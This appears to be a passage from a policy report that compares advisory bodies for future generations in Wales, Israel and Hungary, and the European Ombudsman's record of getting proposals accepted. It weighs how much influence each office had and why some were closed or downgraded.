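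The rejections concern what the committee called the most pressing challenge for the Act. Walker wanted ministers to ring-fence money for prevention, so that public bodies could not spend it on anything else. The Welsh Government objected that this would reduce the bodies' control over their own budgets, and that preventive spending is hard to separate from other spending. Councils had been asking for fewer restrictions on their funding, so this reply wasn't unreasonable. But the government gave much the same reply to the Auditor General, who had recommended exploring ways to encourage prevention other than ring-fencing, such as understanding current spending better. The Senedd committee pointed out that the Auditor General's approach could involve less ring-fencing, and asked the next government to reconsider.

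Advice on partnerships has had even less success. Howe and Walker both repeatedly asked the government to simplify the overlapping boards and committees on which public bodies have to sit, and an earlier Senedd committee asked for the same thing in 2021. That year a new law added another layer, the corporate joint committees, and in 2026 the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee found that little had changed. The government has now accepted the recommendation in principle and plans a review. So far the advice has failed in what seems a fair test of an advisory office, since the reform has wide support and requires no large new budget.

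Walker has had partial success in extending the Act to more organisations. He supported adding eight public bodies in 2024, but complained to the committee that they should have been included as soon as they were set up. He has also written to the government asking it to widen its criteria so that the Act could cover bodies such as Estyn, the schools inspectorate. Hutt told the committee that the government had not reviewed the criteria.

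### What the Auditor General and the Senedd found

In *No Time to Lose*, published in April 2025, the Auditor General reached a mixed verdict. The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee quotes his finding that the Act is "changing conversations", influencing longer-term planning and affecting day-to-day decisions. But he also found public bodies that had given it little or no explicit consideration, and concluded that it was not driving the intended system-wide change. He singled out the health system as needing to make more progress. His report is probably the best independent evidence available, because his staff examine the public bodies directly and he doesn't run the programme he is judging.

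The committee reached a similar conclusion in March 2026, after gathering evidence for seven months. It found good practice in some places, slow implementation overall, and too much talk about the Act compared with what people saw in their communities. The Senedd's press release, *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026), was blunter than the report, which also warned against expecting too much of one law after ten years.

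The people responsible for the Act did not really dispute this. Walker told the committee that Wales was not on track to meet the seven goals, although public bodies were getting better at applying the Act. Hutt said that the government was proud of the law but not content with the outcomes. The minister, the commissioner and the auditor all agree that the results fall short, and on that they can be trusted. Their accounts of the improvements are less reliable, because the minister and the commissioner have an interest in claiming credit.

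Peter Davies, a former sustainable development commissioner, told the committee that some bodies still comply with the Act through a separate process, when the Act should be the basis of their ordinary planning. Members of the public had a similar impression of consultations. One participant in the committee's discussions said the council listened only about minor matters, "like picking benches for a park". Others praised work in Swansea and Torfaen, but described these as exceptions. Wales Environment Link, a network of environmental groups that campaigns on these issues, cited an estimate that half of Welsh Government spending harms the climate and nature. The committee did not test the estimate, but even a much lower figure would be awkward for a government with a legal duty to pursue a resilient and globally responsible Wales.

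Several of the committee's witnesses said that no one had successfully used the Act to challenge a public body's decision. Food Sense Wales mentioned failed attempts to use it against planning decisions on fast-food outlets.

The Act's reputation abroad is much better than its record in Wales. Jane Davidson, a former minister and one of its original proponents, told the Senedd committee that the UK Foreign Office considers it the biggest source of soft power Wales has ever had. Smyth lists several places that took up similar ideas, including Gibraltar, which appointed a commissioner in 2018, and Scotland, which announced in 2021 that it would do the same. The Welsh office probably deserves part of the credit for this influence. But other governments copied the model before anyone had shown that it worked, so its popularity is not evidence that it changes decisions.

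### Too little money, and no way to save it

The office's small size may be part of the explanation. It has about £1.6 million a year to advise 56 bodies, monitor their objectives and write a large statutory report, while the public sector it covers spends almost £30 billion.

Reviews cost extra, and since the accounting rules changed, the office can no longer save up for them. Walker has to pay for a review out of a single year's budget or ask the government for more money, which is awkward when he wants to review the government itself. Nobody seems to have intended the change to restrict his powers, but it has done so without a vote on the Act.

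The Senedd committee called this "unacceptable" and asked Hutt for an answer before the Senedd dissolved in April 2026. The committee proposed moving the commissioner's funding and appointment to the Senedd, with a target of early 2029. Calvin Jones, the economist who supplied the budget figures, asked for a statutory funding mechanism.

The pressure is likely to grow because Senedd terms are shortening from five years to four. The commissioner's statutory reports follow the electoral timetable, so they will fall due more often and leave less staff time for reviews. Hutt thought the faster cycle could strengthen the office by adding urgency, but she conceded that it might affect resources.

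### Since the May 2026 election

The new Plaid Cymru-led government appears to have done little about any of this in public so far. Its September programme did not mention the review of the Act that Plaid had promised. Walker wants updated answers by 1 November, which should show whether ministers will reconsider the rejection on prevention.

The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee recommended later deadlines, with a full review of the partnership structures by June 2027 and changes to the Act in effect before the 2030 election. Its recommendations, like the commissioner's, are not binding.

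## Why did Israel close its commission after one term?

Israel's Commission for Future Generations stopped working in 2006, when the Speaker of the Knesset did not replace its first commissioner, Shlomo Shoham, at the end of his term. The official reason was cost. A more likely one is that many Knesset members resented an unelected official telling them in public what future generations needed, and by then the commission had few political allies.

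### A smaller office than its founder wanted

The idea for the commission came from Yosef "Tommy" Lapid, who led the secular-liberal party Shinui. His first bill would have created a separate public corporation that ministers had to consult before issuing regulations of special interest to future generations. The coalition government agreed only to a weaker version, a unit inside parliament that worked on legislation. This history comes from *The Success and Failure of Institutions for Future Generations* (Kopča, 2024), a bachelor's thesis that includes an interview with the former deputy commissioner, Nira Lamay Rachlevsky.

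Shoham, a retired judge, already knew the bill. The Knesset's *Protocol No. 159 of the Constitution, Law and Justice Committee* (2000) lists him as the committee's legal adviser when the bill came up for a vote. Rachlevsky thought Shoham's legal background helped him greatly as commissioner because he could react quickly to draft laws.

The Knesset passed the final version, *Knesset Law (Amendment No. 14)* (2001), on 19 March 2001. It covers twelve fields: the environment, natural resources, science, development, education, health, the economy, demography, planning and building, quality of life, technology and law. The Constitution Committee could add others. The list omits defence and foreign affairs, which take up much of Israeli politics. Shoham later said that the commission had never worked on law, although it was on the list.

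The commission had its own line in the Knesset's budget, and the Knesset's House Committee decided how many staff it could have. The law set no figure for either, and the commission's own English-language brochure gives none. Shoham acknowledged in 2010 that critics had thought his staff too large.

### How a bill reached the commissioner

The Knesset secretariat sent Shoham every bill, and the committees sent him any regulations that needed their approval or advice, unless these were confidential. He chose the ones that mattered to future generations and notified the Speaker, who told the chairs of the relevant committees. Each chair then had to invite him to the discussion and agree a date with him.

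While preparing, the commissioner could demand documents from any body that the State Comptroller audits, including ministries, local authorities and state companies. A minister could refuse if disclosure might endanger national security, foreign relations or public safety, but still had to release any harmless parts.

Members of the Knesset then received a summary of his opinion with the bill. It went into the explanatory notes if he finished before the first reading, and into an appendix if he finished later. He could also attend almost any committee meeting without an invitation. But nobody had to respond to his opinion on a bill, so in this respect his position was weaker than the Welsh commissioner's after a section 20 review.

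The brochure's flow chart shows that Shoham did not have to submit an opinion if a committee agreed in advance to make the changes he wanted. This must have suited both sides, since the chair avoided a critical note on the bill and Shoham got his amendment. But it also means that some of his successes may have left no published opinion.

### Could he delay a law?

Sources differ in how they describe the commission's right to enough time to prepare an opinion. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) calls it perhaps the commission's most significant power. Rose classes it as a suspensive veto. NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations* reports the view of the World Future Council, a campaigning foundation, that the commission had an "informal veto power".

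Israel's commissioner had no legal power to hold up a bill, so "informal" is right and Rose's classification is too strong. Section 34(e) of the law requires the committee chair to allow the commissioner reasonable time, and the Hebrew text leaves the amount to the discretion of "the committee chair". The confusion may come from the commission's unofficial English translation, which has "at his discretion" just after a mention of the commissioner, making the decision seem to be his.

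Shoham could still cause a delay in practice. Suppose a chair wanted to finish a bill next week and Shoham asked for a month to collect data. The chair could offer three days and call that reasonable, but would risk a public argument with a retired judge about rushing the bill. It might be easier to give him the month or change the clause he disliked.

Shoham seems to have used the power to delay laws sparingly. In a passage the foundation quotes, he wrote that delays risked "drawing antagonism from all sides", so he rarely invoked the power, and then only behind the scenes. In 2010 he told the House Committee that the commission had not been a body that delays laws, and that he would not mind losing the clause. He had a reason to play down the power, because he was trying to save the office at the time, but his account fits the law.

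### The coast, pensions and food advertising

The Knesset's *Protocol No. 127 of the House Committee* (2010) records Shoham's own figures for his five years. The commission dealt with 273 issues, including 93 bills. It wrote 145 opinions and position papers and made 73 recommendations on legislation.

Kopča, citing an Israeli source, makes the much stronger claim that the commission initiated 93 bills that passed and 73 that did not. This is almost certainly a garbled version of the same numbers. The brochure did claim a power to initiate bills, but the law contains no such power, and Shoham would probably have mentioned 93 new laws if he had been responsible for them. Shoham's figures show how busy the office was but don't measure how often it changed anything.

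There are a few individual cases, though most of the evidence for them comes from people who worked there.

| Subject | What the commission wanted | Reported result | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediterranean coast | Controls on development on both sides of the waterline | The Coastline Act opens by calling the coast the property of the public and future generations | Rachlevsky, interviewed by Kopča |
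| Pensions | A response to the pension funds' deficit | Shoham sat on the steering committee for a new mandatory pension law | The commission's brochure |
| Food advertising | A ban on advertising food harmful to children | The commission "initiated and pushed" the ban | Kopča, from an Israeli source |

The coastal case is the most specific, because it identifies text that the commission says it put into a law. An opening declaration can influence how judges and planners read the rest of an act, but it does not prohibit building on a beach. Shoham also told the House Committee that his office had started the Knesset's work on raising the retirement age, but this claim is weaker because a government with a pension deficit already has a good reason to raise it. The source for the third case is at least not a commission official, but Kopča relied on online translation of Hebrew articles and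 does not explain who else supported the ban or whether it took effect.

Teschner, a researcher at the Knesset's research centre, attributed the closure partly to members' feeling that the commission had "received too much authority to interfere in their work". Their annoyance may be the best independent sign that the commission mattered, although it does not prove that the commission changed the laws they passed.

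### An empty post, then a repeal

The law protected the commissioner much better than it protected the commission. The Speaker could remove the commissioner during his five-year term only for misconduct, permanent incapacity or a serious conviction, and only after a hearing and with the House Committee's consent. The Speaker was supposed to have a successor in place at least 30 days before the term ended, but only "as far as possible". A member of the commission's staff was meant to fill in during any vacancy.

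Shoham's term ended in 2006. Rose's date of 2005 looks too early, because a five-year term under a law passed in March 2001 could not have ended before spring 2006, and Shoham said he had served five years. A book chapter on the commission, *Institutions for a Sustainable Future* (2021), also describes it as working through 2006. The Knesset's *Protocol No. 45 of the House Committee* (2006), dated 30 October, lists him as the former commissioner. That day's agenda included a request from Avigdor Yitzhaki, the chair of the governing coalition, to bring forward a bill abolishing the post.

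Kopča dates the abolition to 2007, but the law was still in force on 23 November 2010, when the House Committee discussed another repeal bill. Yariv Levin, who chaired the committee and co-sponsored the bill, said there was a commissioner in law but not in practice. The formal repeal therefore came more than four years after the commission's work had stopped. It had probably happened by the time the Knesset's *Future Generations Commission Bill* (2021) proposed creating a commission from scratch.

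Rachlevsky considered the failure to appoint a successor a breach of the law. A petition to the Supreme Court did not lead to an appointment. Even Moshe Gafni, the other sponsor of the 2010 bill, agreed that the Knesset was breaking its own law, but he thought the solution was to repeal it.

### Was cost the real reason?

Rachlevsky called the cost argument an "excuse". She had worked at the commission and was not neutral, but she was probably right. Members who only wanted to save money could have had the House Committee cut the commission's staff. They were also still trying to abolish it in 2010, after four years without a commissioner.

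A better version of the argument was that the commission duplicated other work. By 2010 the Knesset's Research and Information Center had grown a lot, and Gafni and other members thought it could do the commission's job. Rachel Adatto of the Kadima party added that environmental thinking had become normal in the Knesset since 2001, so members no longer needed someone to make them look ahead. The commission's defenders replied that the centre answered members' requests and did not start its own inquiries. It also supplied data without making recommendations.

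Levin saw that last difference as a reason to prefer the centre. He accepted that members needed forecasts, but objected that a commissioner for future generations was an unelected person with opinions like anyone else's. He said he could argue with another member as an equal, but disagreeing with the commissioner put him at a disadvantage in public, even though he was free to ignore the advice.

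This objection is serious even though the commission lacked binding powers. Dov Khenin, a member who wanted to reform the office, pointed out that the Knesset had gone against the commissioner before and could do so again. He also expected short-term pressures to prevail most of the time anyway, so he saw a voice for the long term as a modest correction. But Levin worried more about prestige than legal power. He still wanted to abolish the post after Shoham offered to give up the clause on delay and suggested calling the post an "adviser".

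Gafni objected more broadly that legal advisers, the State Comptroller and the Supreme Court already constrained elected members, and that the commissioner was one more overseer. Levin feared that a future commissioner might be a former judge who wanted to continue the court's activism inside parliament. Shoham replied that the next commissioner could be a professor of ecology.

These arguments date from 2010, so they cannot prove why the Speaker left the post empty in 2006. But Rachlevsky described the earlier period similarly. She recalled that some politicians disliked the media attention Shoham got and questioned his right to speak for future generations. She wondered whether the commission would have survived if he had spoken only to members of the Knesset. *The Future Generations Commission*, a Reichman University position paper by Akerman and Grama, argues that politicians did not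 want another body forcing them to take long-term decisions, although "forcing" exaggerates the commission's legal powers.

### Friends and enemies

Shoham gave the House Committee a more political explanation. He said the attempt to get rid of the commission began when the government, the prime minister and the Speaker all changed, and that it followed cases in which the commission had backed long-term measures that hurt particular interests. Rachlevsky also suspected business groups, which at the time saw environmental intervention as a cost to the economy. Both had lost their jobs, and neither account identifies a company or a bill, so the role of these interests remains a suspicion.

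The change of government is easier to confirm. Shinui, the party that had created the commission, lost all its seats in the 2006 election and could no longer defend it in parliament. Support there had been weak even before that. The Knesset's *Protocol No. 1 of the Subcommittee on the Commissioner for Future Generations* (2003) lists two members at the subcommittee's first meeting. *Protocol No. 3* (2004) lists the chair as the only subcommittee member at the meeting where Shoham presented his annual report.

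The loss of Shinui probably explains why nobody saved the commission more than why others wanted it closed. Yitzhaki belonged to Kadima, which led the government in 2006. In 2010 Levin's party, Likud, was in power and Kadima was in opposition, and both parties supported repeal. If Shoham had been the only problem, the Speaker could have appointed someone quieter, as Rachlevsky had expected.

Most plausibly, members' resentment was the motive for closing the commission, and the end of Shoham's term gave them an easy opportunity. The case shows that an office can be abolished even if it can only advise. It is much weaker evidence that strong powers provoke abolition, because the commission's formal powers were modest and it lost its sponsors in the same year as its commissioner. One case is not enough to establish whether a less public style or a different election result would have kept the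 commission open.

Rachlevsky told Kopča that someone had proposed reviving the commission in every parliamentary term since, but never with enough support. The 2021 bill had five sponsors and defined future generations almost exactly as Lapid's original bill had, as future members of the country's population who have not yet been born.

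## What did Hungary's office achieve before and after it was downgraded?

Hungary's office lost most of its legal powers in 2012, but its best-documented successes came afterwards. From 2008 to 2011 a separate Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations, Sándor Fülöp, investigated complaints and could take polluters to court. Since 2012 a deputy to the general ombudsman has done the job, and his main successes have been in the Constitutional Court, which ruled against weaker protection for groundwater in 2018 and for forests in 2020. These rulings don't show that the downgrade helped, because they rely on a new constitution that took effect the same day, and the deputy cannot petition the court himself.

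### An ombudsman all the parties supported

The campaign for the office began with Védegylet ("Protect the Future"), a civil society group that in 2000 put forward a draft law by László Sólyom, the first president of the Constitutional Court. According to *An Institution for a Sustainable Future* (Debisso and Szabó, 2021), politicians were indifferent at first, so Védegylet and other groups set up a committee that acted as a shadow ombudsman, took on cases and published annual reports. Sólyom became President of Hungary in 2005 and kept supporting the idea.

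Tóth Ambrusné (2010), in *The Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations of Hungary and his Impact*, explains how five parties came to agree on creating the office. After a scandal over a leaked speech by the prime minister, they all wanted to show voters that they could still cooperate. One party objected to the cost of another state institution, so the bill abolished an existing deputy ombudsman's post. Védegylet also held a press conference straight after the parties' meeting, which made it hard for any of them to back out or bargain over the details. About 85% of the powers Védegylet had proposed survived.

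Parliament passed the law almost unanimously in December 2007 but did not elect Fülöp until May 2008, because the parties rejected the President's first three nominees, complaining that he had not consulted them.

### What Fülöp did with his powers

Anyone could complain to Fülöp, and he could open an investigation on his own initiative. His staff could enter any premises and see any documents without a court's permission. Those he investigated had to answer his findings by a deadline but did not have to follow his recommendations.

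He also had stronger options. If an official decision looked illegal and could cause irreversible damage, he could seek its suspension. He could call on anyone to stop harming the environment and, if their answer was unsatisfactory, ask a court to stop them. Tóth Ambrusné, who worked for the office as a legal adviser, describes these as "measures of direct legal effect", although a judge decided whether polluters had to stop.

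Fülöp rarely used his powers against polluters. Krajnyák (2023), in *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights*, explains that suing them seemed too close to the work of the environmental authorities and might have made the office less independent of the government. He therefore mostly did what ordinary ombudsmen do, which is investigate, make recommendations and use the press.

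Tóth Ambrusné gives figures for Fülöp's first 18 months, to the end of 2009. The office received 422 complaints, opened 271 investigations and finished 97 of them. Fülöp issued a formal statement in 37 cases and found improprieties in 26. She attributes the large backlog to setting up the office and training staff at the same time. He also took part in 81 consultations on draft laws, proposed 17 new laws or amendments, and filed one petition with the Constitutional Court. She does not say what share of his proposals was adopted.

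The individual cases she describes are more informative, partly because they include failures. In one, a civic organisation complained about a power plant that the authorities had already approved at Szerencs, in the buffer zone of a wine-growing World Heritage site. Fülöp found that growing grass to fuel the plant would endanger the traditional vineyards and landscape, and that no authority had assessed this. The supervisory authority rejected his recommendations, and a court sided with the authority. But his investigation had also revealed that Hungary had not properly implemented the World Heritage Convention. Fülöp recommended a World Heritage Act, and the culture ministry accepted the idea and involved him in the drafting.

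Fülöp had more success with local plans that were still drafts. A Budapest district did not pass a plan for denser building near a busy motorway, and decided to commission an impact assessment. Piliscsaba reviewed a plan to extract water from an area that was already losing more than it gained, and Miskolc revised its draft emergency rules for smog. But the council of Páty had already approved a golf course, a hotel and up to 1,600 homes when Fülöp objected, and it refused to change its mind. His own office selected these few cases, but it makes sense that advice works better before a council has publicly committed itself.

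One success concerned an existing problem, noise from a fibreboard factory in Mohács. After residents complained, Fülöp found that the environmental inspectorate should have made the operator submit a plan to reduce the noise. The authorities then measured it and decided to take action. Tóth Ambrusné counts this as a direct impact, though she does not report whether the factory became quieter.

Ministers were harder to influence. Fülöp had a right to comment on draft laws affecting the environment, but ministries sometimes sent him the drafts too late or not at all. The government also withheld the documents he needed to help prepare Hungary's positions in the European Union. Members of parliament did propose amendments matching his comments on a forestry bill. His campaign for a greener 2010 budget, which included a conference and a letter to the prime minister, had no effect.

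### The merger of 2012

Fidesz and its ally KDNP won a two-thirds majority in 2010 and wrote a new constitution, the Fundamental Law. It took effect on 1 January 2012, together with an act that replaced the separate ombudsmen with a single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights. The commissioner has two deputies, one for future generations and one for national minorities.

Krajnyák notes that the official explanation of the constitution's text does not make clear why such a large change was necessary. Some lawyers argued that separate ombudsmen could interpret the law differently and come into conflict. Fülöp replied that environmental cases need expertise in several fields, from energy to planning, and that an ombudsman inside a hierarchy could not analyse them properly.

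He also asked the Constitutional Court to review the abolition of the old system. But the reform had made the new commissioner the legal successor to Fülöp's office, and the commissioner did not want to continue the case. The new deputy could not pursue it himself, and the court rejected the petition in 2012.

The table uses Krajnyák's legal study for the powers and Tóth Ambrusné for the first office's staff and budget.

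| | Parliamentary Commissioner, 2008–2011 | Deputy Commissioner, since 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Election | Two-thirds of parliament, for six years, on the President's nomination | Two-thirds of parliament, for six years; the general ombudsman nominated the present deputy both times |
| Staff | 35, including 19 lawyers | Part of the merged office; Krajnyák mentions growth in staff but gives no number |
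| Budget | 266.8 million forints in 2009, 259.2 million in 2010 | Krajnyák gives no figure |
| Opening inquiries | After a complaint or on his own initiative | Can propose an inquiry to the general ombudsman and take part in it |
| Access to courts | Could sue polluters, challenge official decisions and petition the Constitutional Court | Can propose that the general ombudsman petition the Constitutional Court; cannot sue polluters |
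| Halting environmental damage | Could call on anyone to stop, then ask a court to intervene | No such power |
| Who signs | The commissioner | The deputy issues his own opinions and proposals for laws; the general ombudsman leads inquiries and files petitions |

Debisso and Szabó argue that the merger did not necessarily weaken the office, because the deputy is "procedurally autonomous" in his own field and gains from working closely with the general ombudsman. Szabó is a former deputy, so he was partly assessing his own post, but he is right about some of the work. The deputy can warn institutions and the public, monitor the national sustainability strategy and propose laws on his own. Rose's claim that he reaches the government only through the general ombudsman is therefore too strong. But the deputy needs the general ombudsman's agreement for the formal steps that other bodies find hardest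 to ignore, including opening an inquiry and going to the Constitutional Court.

The commissioner and his deputy also worked together on cases that neither post fully covers. In 2013 the town of Ózd closed some public standpipes because poor families had not paid their debts. In a joint report, the two argued that everyone has a right to a minimum amount of drinking water, whatever they can afford, and that water also needs protection for future generations.

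### Groundwater, forests and the Constitutional Court

The old constitution included a right to a healthy environment but did not mention future generations. Article P of the Fundamental Law makes natural resources, including forests, water reserves and native species, the "common heritage of the nation", and requires the state and everyone else to preserve them for future generations. Most of the deputy's court work relies on this article.

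It also relies on the principle of non-derogation, under which the state may not reduce the level of environmental protection already reached. Fülöp had asked for the new constitution to state this principle, together with precaution, prevention and the idea that polluters should pay. The drafters included none of the four in that form. He had also proposed that the text refer to future generations, which it does several times. Krajnyák calls this proposal "undoubtedly successful". Fülöp may have helped, but the preamble presents the nation as an alliance of past, present and future Hungarians, so the drafters may have wanted to mention future generations anyway.

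The Constitutional Court later adopted much of what the drafters had left out. Krajnyák describes four rulings that involved the deputy or reflected his arguments.

In 2017 the court considered the sale of land in Natura 2000 areas, the European Union's network of protected nature sites. The commissioner and the deputy submitted a joint opinion, and the court relied on it in concluding that selling the land without a legal guarantee of its protection breached Article P.

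The 2018 case concerned a law that would have let people drill and use groundwater wells without limits. The President of the Republic brought the case, and both his petition and the ruling cited the deputy's arguments. The court found the rules unconstitutional because they reduced the protection of a resource that belongs to the nation's common heritage. It also made precaution a constitutional test, so lawmakers must take account of serious environmental risks before the harm is certain.

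A 2019 ruling required the law to be clearer about how authorities disclose environmental information in their decisions. The deputy had argued that people need this information to protect their right to a healthy environment.

The deputy's clearest success was in 2020. He asked the commissioner to challenge parts of the Forest Act and the Nature Protection Act that weakened forest protection, and the court annulled those parts for breaching the non-derogation principle. The court also reasoned that the state holds natural assets as a trustee for future generations and must protect those assets even against the economic interests of people alive today.

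The deputy had much more influence in the forest case than in the groundwater case. The court would have heard the groundwater case without him, and environmental groups and the Hungarian Academy of Sciences supported the same side. The court cited him, so he may have improved the argument, but the result could easily have been the same without him. The forest petition began with his request and led the court to annul the provisions, though somebody else might eventually have brought a similar case.

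The court can also protect future generations without any obvious help from the deputy. 24.hu's *Lejár a határidő az Alaptörvény-ellenes klímatörvény módosítására* (2026) describes a 2025 ruling that struck down part of the climate law for conflicting with fairness between generations, precaution and prevention, but does not mention the deputy. The court's interest in these ideas may come partly from its own judges. Szabó, the former deputy, now sits on the court and publicly explained the climate ruling, as Infostart's *Bemutatták a civilek klímatörvény-javaslatát, most a kormányon a sor* (2026) reported.

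Although the court's judgment was binding, parliament seems to have missed the 30 June 2026 deadline for writing new climate rules, since environmental groups were presenting their own draft for the government to consider on 9 July.

### What happened to the forests next

The forest ruling protected the forests only until 2022, when the government issued an emergency decree allowing widespread clear-cutting (felling all the trees in an area) on the grounds that people needed firewood. Opposition members of parliament challenged the decree in the Constitutional Court, which did not rule on the substance for three years. According to Portfolio's *Két, még az Orbán-kormány ügyében hozott jogszabály miatt fordult Alkotmánybírósághoz az ombudsman* (2026), parliament put the rules into an ordinary law in 2025. The President vetoed it and warned that the loss of protection might be unconstitutional,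 but parliament corrected only formal errors. The court closed the opposition's case as no longer relevant because the decree had become a law.

In November 2026 Portfolio reported that the general ombudsman, Imre Juhász, had challenged the law at the request of his deputy, Gyula Bándi. Juhász also challenged a decree that treats oil and gas extraction in Natura 2000 areas as an overriding public interest, even where it significantly affects strictly protected species. In both petitions, he argues that the rules reduce existing protection. The court has no deadline for deciding the petitions.

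Bándi has been the deputy since 2017, but the petitions came about four years after the clear-cutting decree. Portfolio links the timing to Juhász's arrival. Juhász was well placed to bring such a case, since he had spent 12 years as a constitutional judge and briefly led the court, as he told Magyar Nemzet in *Súlyos alkotmányos kérdés merült fel a választások kapcsán* (2026). But he became general ombudsman in September 2025, and the government that made the rules lost power in 2026. Either change could have made the petitions easier to file, and it is not clear whether an earlier commissioner refused to file them. An independent ombudsman with Fülöp's powers could have petitioned the court without waiting for the general ombudsman.

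### The deputy's opinions and proposals

Outside the Constitutional Court, the deputy has had mixed results. In 2019 he proposed a major reform of environmental liability, including financial guarantees from businesses, a state fund for urgent clean-ups and rules for past pollution. Several ministries and the Prosecutor General's Office contributed to the proposal, but parliament had not adopted it when Krajnyák finished her study in 2023.

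In 2020 the deputy objected to a bill that would have made it easier to drill irrigation wells. According to the commissioner's annual report, the final law was better than the first draft but left some of the deputy's constitutional concerns for the government to resolve. The deputy seems to have had partial influence, though the evidence comes from his own institution.

The deputy also asked the commissioner to challenge a local planning decree in a town near Lake Balaton. The commissioner took the case to the Curia, Hungary's supreme court, which annulled the disputed provisions. In 2018 the deputy also proposed giving the lake legal personhood. Krajnyák reports the proposal but no change in the lake's legal status.

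She says she selected a handful of the deputy's achievements because his work was too extensive to cover fully. Her examples therefore show what the office can do at its best, but not how often it succeeds, and they cannot be compared directly with the 422 complaints and 97 completed investigations of Fülöp's first 18 months.

### Did the downgrade make a difference?

The downgrade took away the office's power to sue polluters and made the deputy depend on someone else to open inquiries and petition the Constitutional Court. Its effect on the office's results is much harder to measure than these legal changes, because too many other things changed at about the same time.

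The most important change was to the constitution. Fülöp had to rely on a general right to a healthy environment, while his successors could cite Article P, which protects natural resources for future generations. If he had stayed in an independent office, he might have used Article P to win the same cases they did, and sooner. Or his office might have kept concentrating on complaints and local plans.

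Portfolio's *Valódi függetlenséget ígér a Tisza-kormány a közjogi intézményeknek* (2026) describes how the government elected in 2010 also rebuilt almost the whole public-law system, including the prosecution service, the electoral system, and the powers and membership of the Constitutional Court. The deputy was therefore arguing before a changed Constitutional Court and dealing with a government that had enough votes to change the constitution. A drop in successful recommendations after 2012 could have been due to that government rather than to the office's weaker powers.

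The merger also affected the other specialised ombudsmen, so it is not good evidence that the government wanted to punish Fülöp in particular. His office was about three and a half years old when it closed, and had spent part of that time clearing a backlog. The deputy's post has existed for more than 14 years, so its holders have had far more time to find suitable cases.

A researcher could reduce these problems by comparing similar cases from each period, such as complaints about draft council plans. They could count how many plans councils changed after Fülöp intervened, and how many after a deputy did. The minorities ombudsman went through the same merger under the same government, so that office's record might also help to separate the effect of losing independence from the effect of Article P. But neither comparison would entirely remove the influence of the individuals involved.

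On the available evidence, the old office had better tools for stopping a particular polluter, although it seldom used them, while the new one has been more successful at defending general legal protections. The deputy's best result came when the general ombudsman agreed to file his petition and the court then made a binding decision, so it does not prove that advice alone is enough.

### Since the 2026 election

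Bándi was still in the post in late November 2026. Parliament first elected him by 178 votes to 5, according to Daily News Hungary's *Environmental lawyer Bandi elected as green ombudsman*. It re-elected him on 7 December 2022 with 163 votes in favour, according to the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights' *Dr. Gyula Bándi re-elected as Deputy-Commissioner for Future Generations* (2022). The new term is six years, so it should run until December 2028.

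The new Tisza government, led by Péter Magyar, says it wants to restore the independence of public institutions. Its early reforms would bar people who recently held political office from some posts and give professional and civil groups a larger role in nominations. Parliament would still make many of the final choices by two-thirds vote, which Portfolio warns could let parties block candidates.

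The government also plans a national environmental authority, which should start work in January 2027. It would handle permits and inspections, and have a "green guard" of at least 50 people to act against illegal dumping, forest damage and illegal wells, according to Portfolio's *Nemzetközileg is egyedülálló lehet a kormány által tervezett zöldőrség* (2026). The authority could take some of the action against polluters that Fülöp's office was reluctant to take. But it would be part of the government, so it could not replace an independent critic of government policy.

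No proposal to bring back a separate commissioner seems to have become public by late November. The best opportunity may be the next constitution, which the government planned to start drafting in autumn 2026 (Haász, 2026, *Sulyok Tamás eltakarítása, kevesebb kétharmados törvény, 12 éves képviselői ciklus, vármegyétlenítés*). A smaller reform would let the deputy open inquiries and petition the Constitutional Court in his own name.

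## How do other watchdogs without binding powers get results?

Watchdogs that can only advise do best when they ask for something small and specific, or when another law makes their advice binding. EU institutions accepted 72% of the European Ombudsman's proposals in the latest count, and most of her cases begin with a complaint. The UK government accepted only 23% of the Climate Change Committee recommendations it answered between 2009 and 2020. But Parliament has almost always adopted the emissions limits the committee recommends, and those limits bind the government.

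### Why institutions usually say yes to an ombudsman

The European Ombudsman investigates maladministration in EU institutions and agencies but cannot overrule them. According to the office's *Annual Activity Report of the Authorising Officer by Delegation* (2026), the institutions replied positively to 70 of the 97 proposals (72%) the Ombudsman made in cases closed in 2024. The rate was 82% a year earlier, and the office's target is 80%.

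The European Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025* defines this uptake rate as the percentage of positive replies to all the office's solutions, recommendations and suggestions, so it does not measure results.

Institutions accepted 89% of the European Ombudsman's "solution proposals", which outline a way to settle a case, and 78% of her suggestions for improvement. Her office gives no rate for formal recommendations, but it must be below 72% given the overall average, and she called the responses "disappointing". Cases that reach a public finding of maladministration are usually ones the institution has already declined to settle, so the lower rate doesn't prove that public criticism backfires. The Ombudsman's *Presentation of the 2024 Annual Report to the European Parliament Plenary* describes one case in which the Commission did not implement her recommendations on its procedures. She closed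 the inquiry with a finding of maladministration and promised to keep monitoring the issue.

The rate also leaves out many of the office's successes, because institutions sometimes settle a case before the ombudsman makes a formal proposal. Of the 405 inquiries the office closed in 2025, 255 ended with a settlement or at least a partial solution, and only 17 with a finding of maladministration.

Putting things right for one complainant is easier than changing national policy. If the European Ombudsman thinks the European Commission was wrong to refuse a researcher a report, an official can release it the same afternoon. Nobody else loses money, no minister has to defend the change in parliament, and both sides can base their arguments on the rules on public access to documents. By contrast, when the Welsh commissioner asked ministers to ring-fence spending on prevention, he was asking them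 to take control of money away from councils and health boards, and no existing rule required them to do so. More than a third of the inquiries the European Ombudsman closed in 2025 concerned transparency and accountability, where the remedy is often simple to carry out.

Cases that the office classes as of public importance should be closer to policy advice. Their acceptance rate was 67%, slightly below the overall rate, but a year earlier it was 83%, slightly above the overall rate. The office handles so few of these cases (it opened 49 in 2024 and 31 in 2025) that the difference could easily be chance.

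Changes in general practice can also take much longer than the six months institutions get to follow up on a suggestion. In 2016 the European Ombudsman carried out a major inquiry into how the Commission deals with tobacco lobbyists, and it kept monitoring the issue afterwards. In 2025 it praised the Commission for assessing which of its managers were exposed to the industry and for adopting measures on lobbying. An acceptance rate calculated in 2017 would not have included these changes.

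Sweden's parliamentary ombudsmen are harder to measure this way because many of their decisions criticise something an official has already done, so there may be no proposal for the authority to accept or reject. Their good reputation is evidence that officials take the criticism seriously, but it isn't comparable to the European figure.

### New Zealand's environment commissioner

New Zealand's Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment has advised on policy since 1987, much as a future-generations office does. The Environment Act 1986, which created the post, includes the needs of future generations in its long title among the things environmental management should take into account, but the commissioner's mandate is the environment as a whole.

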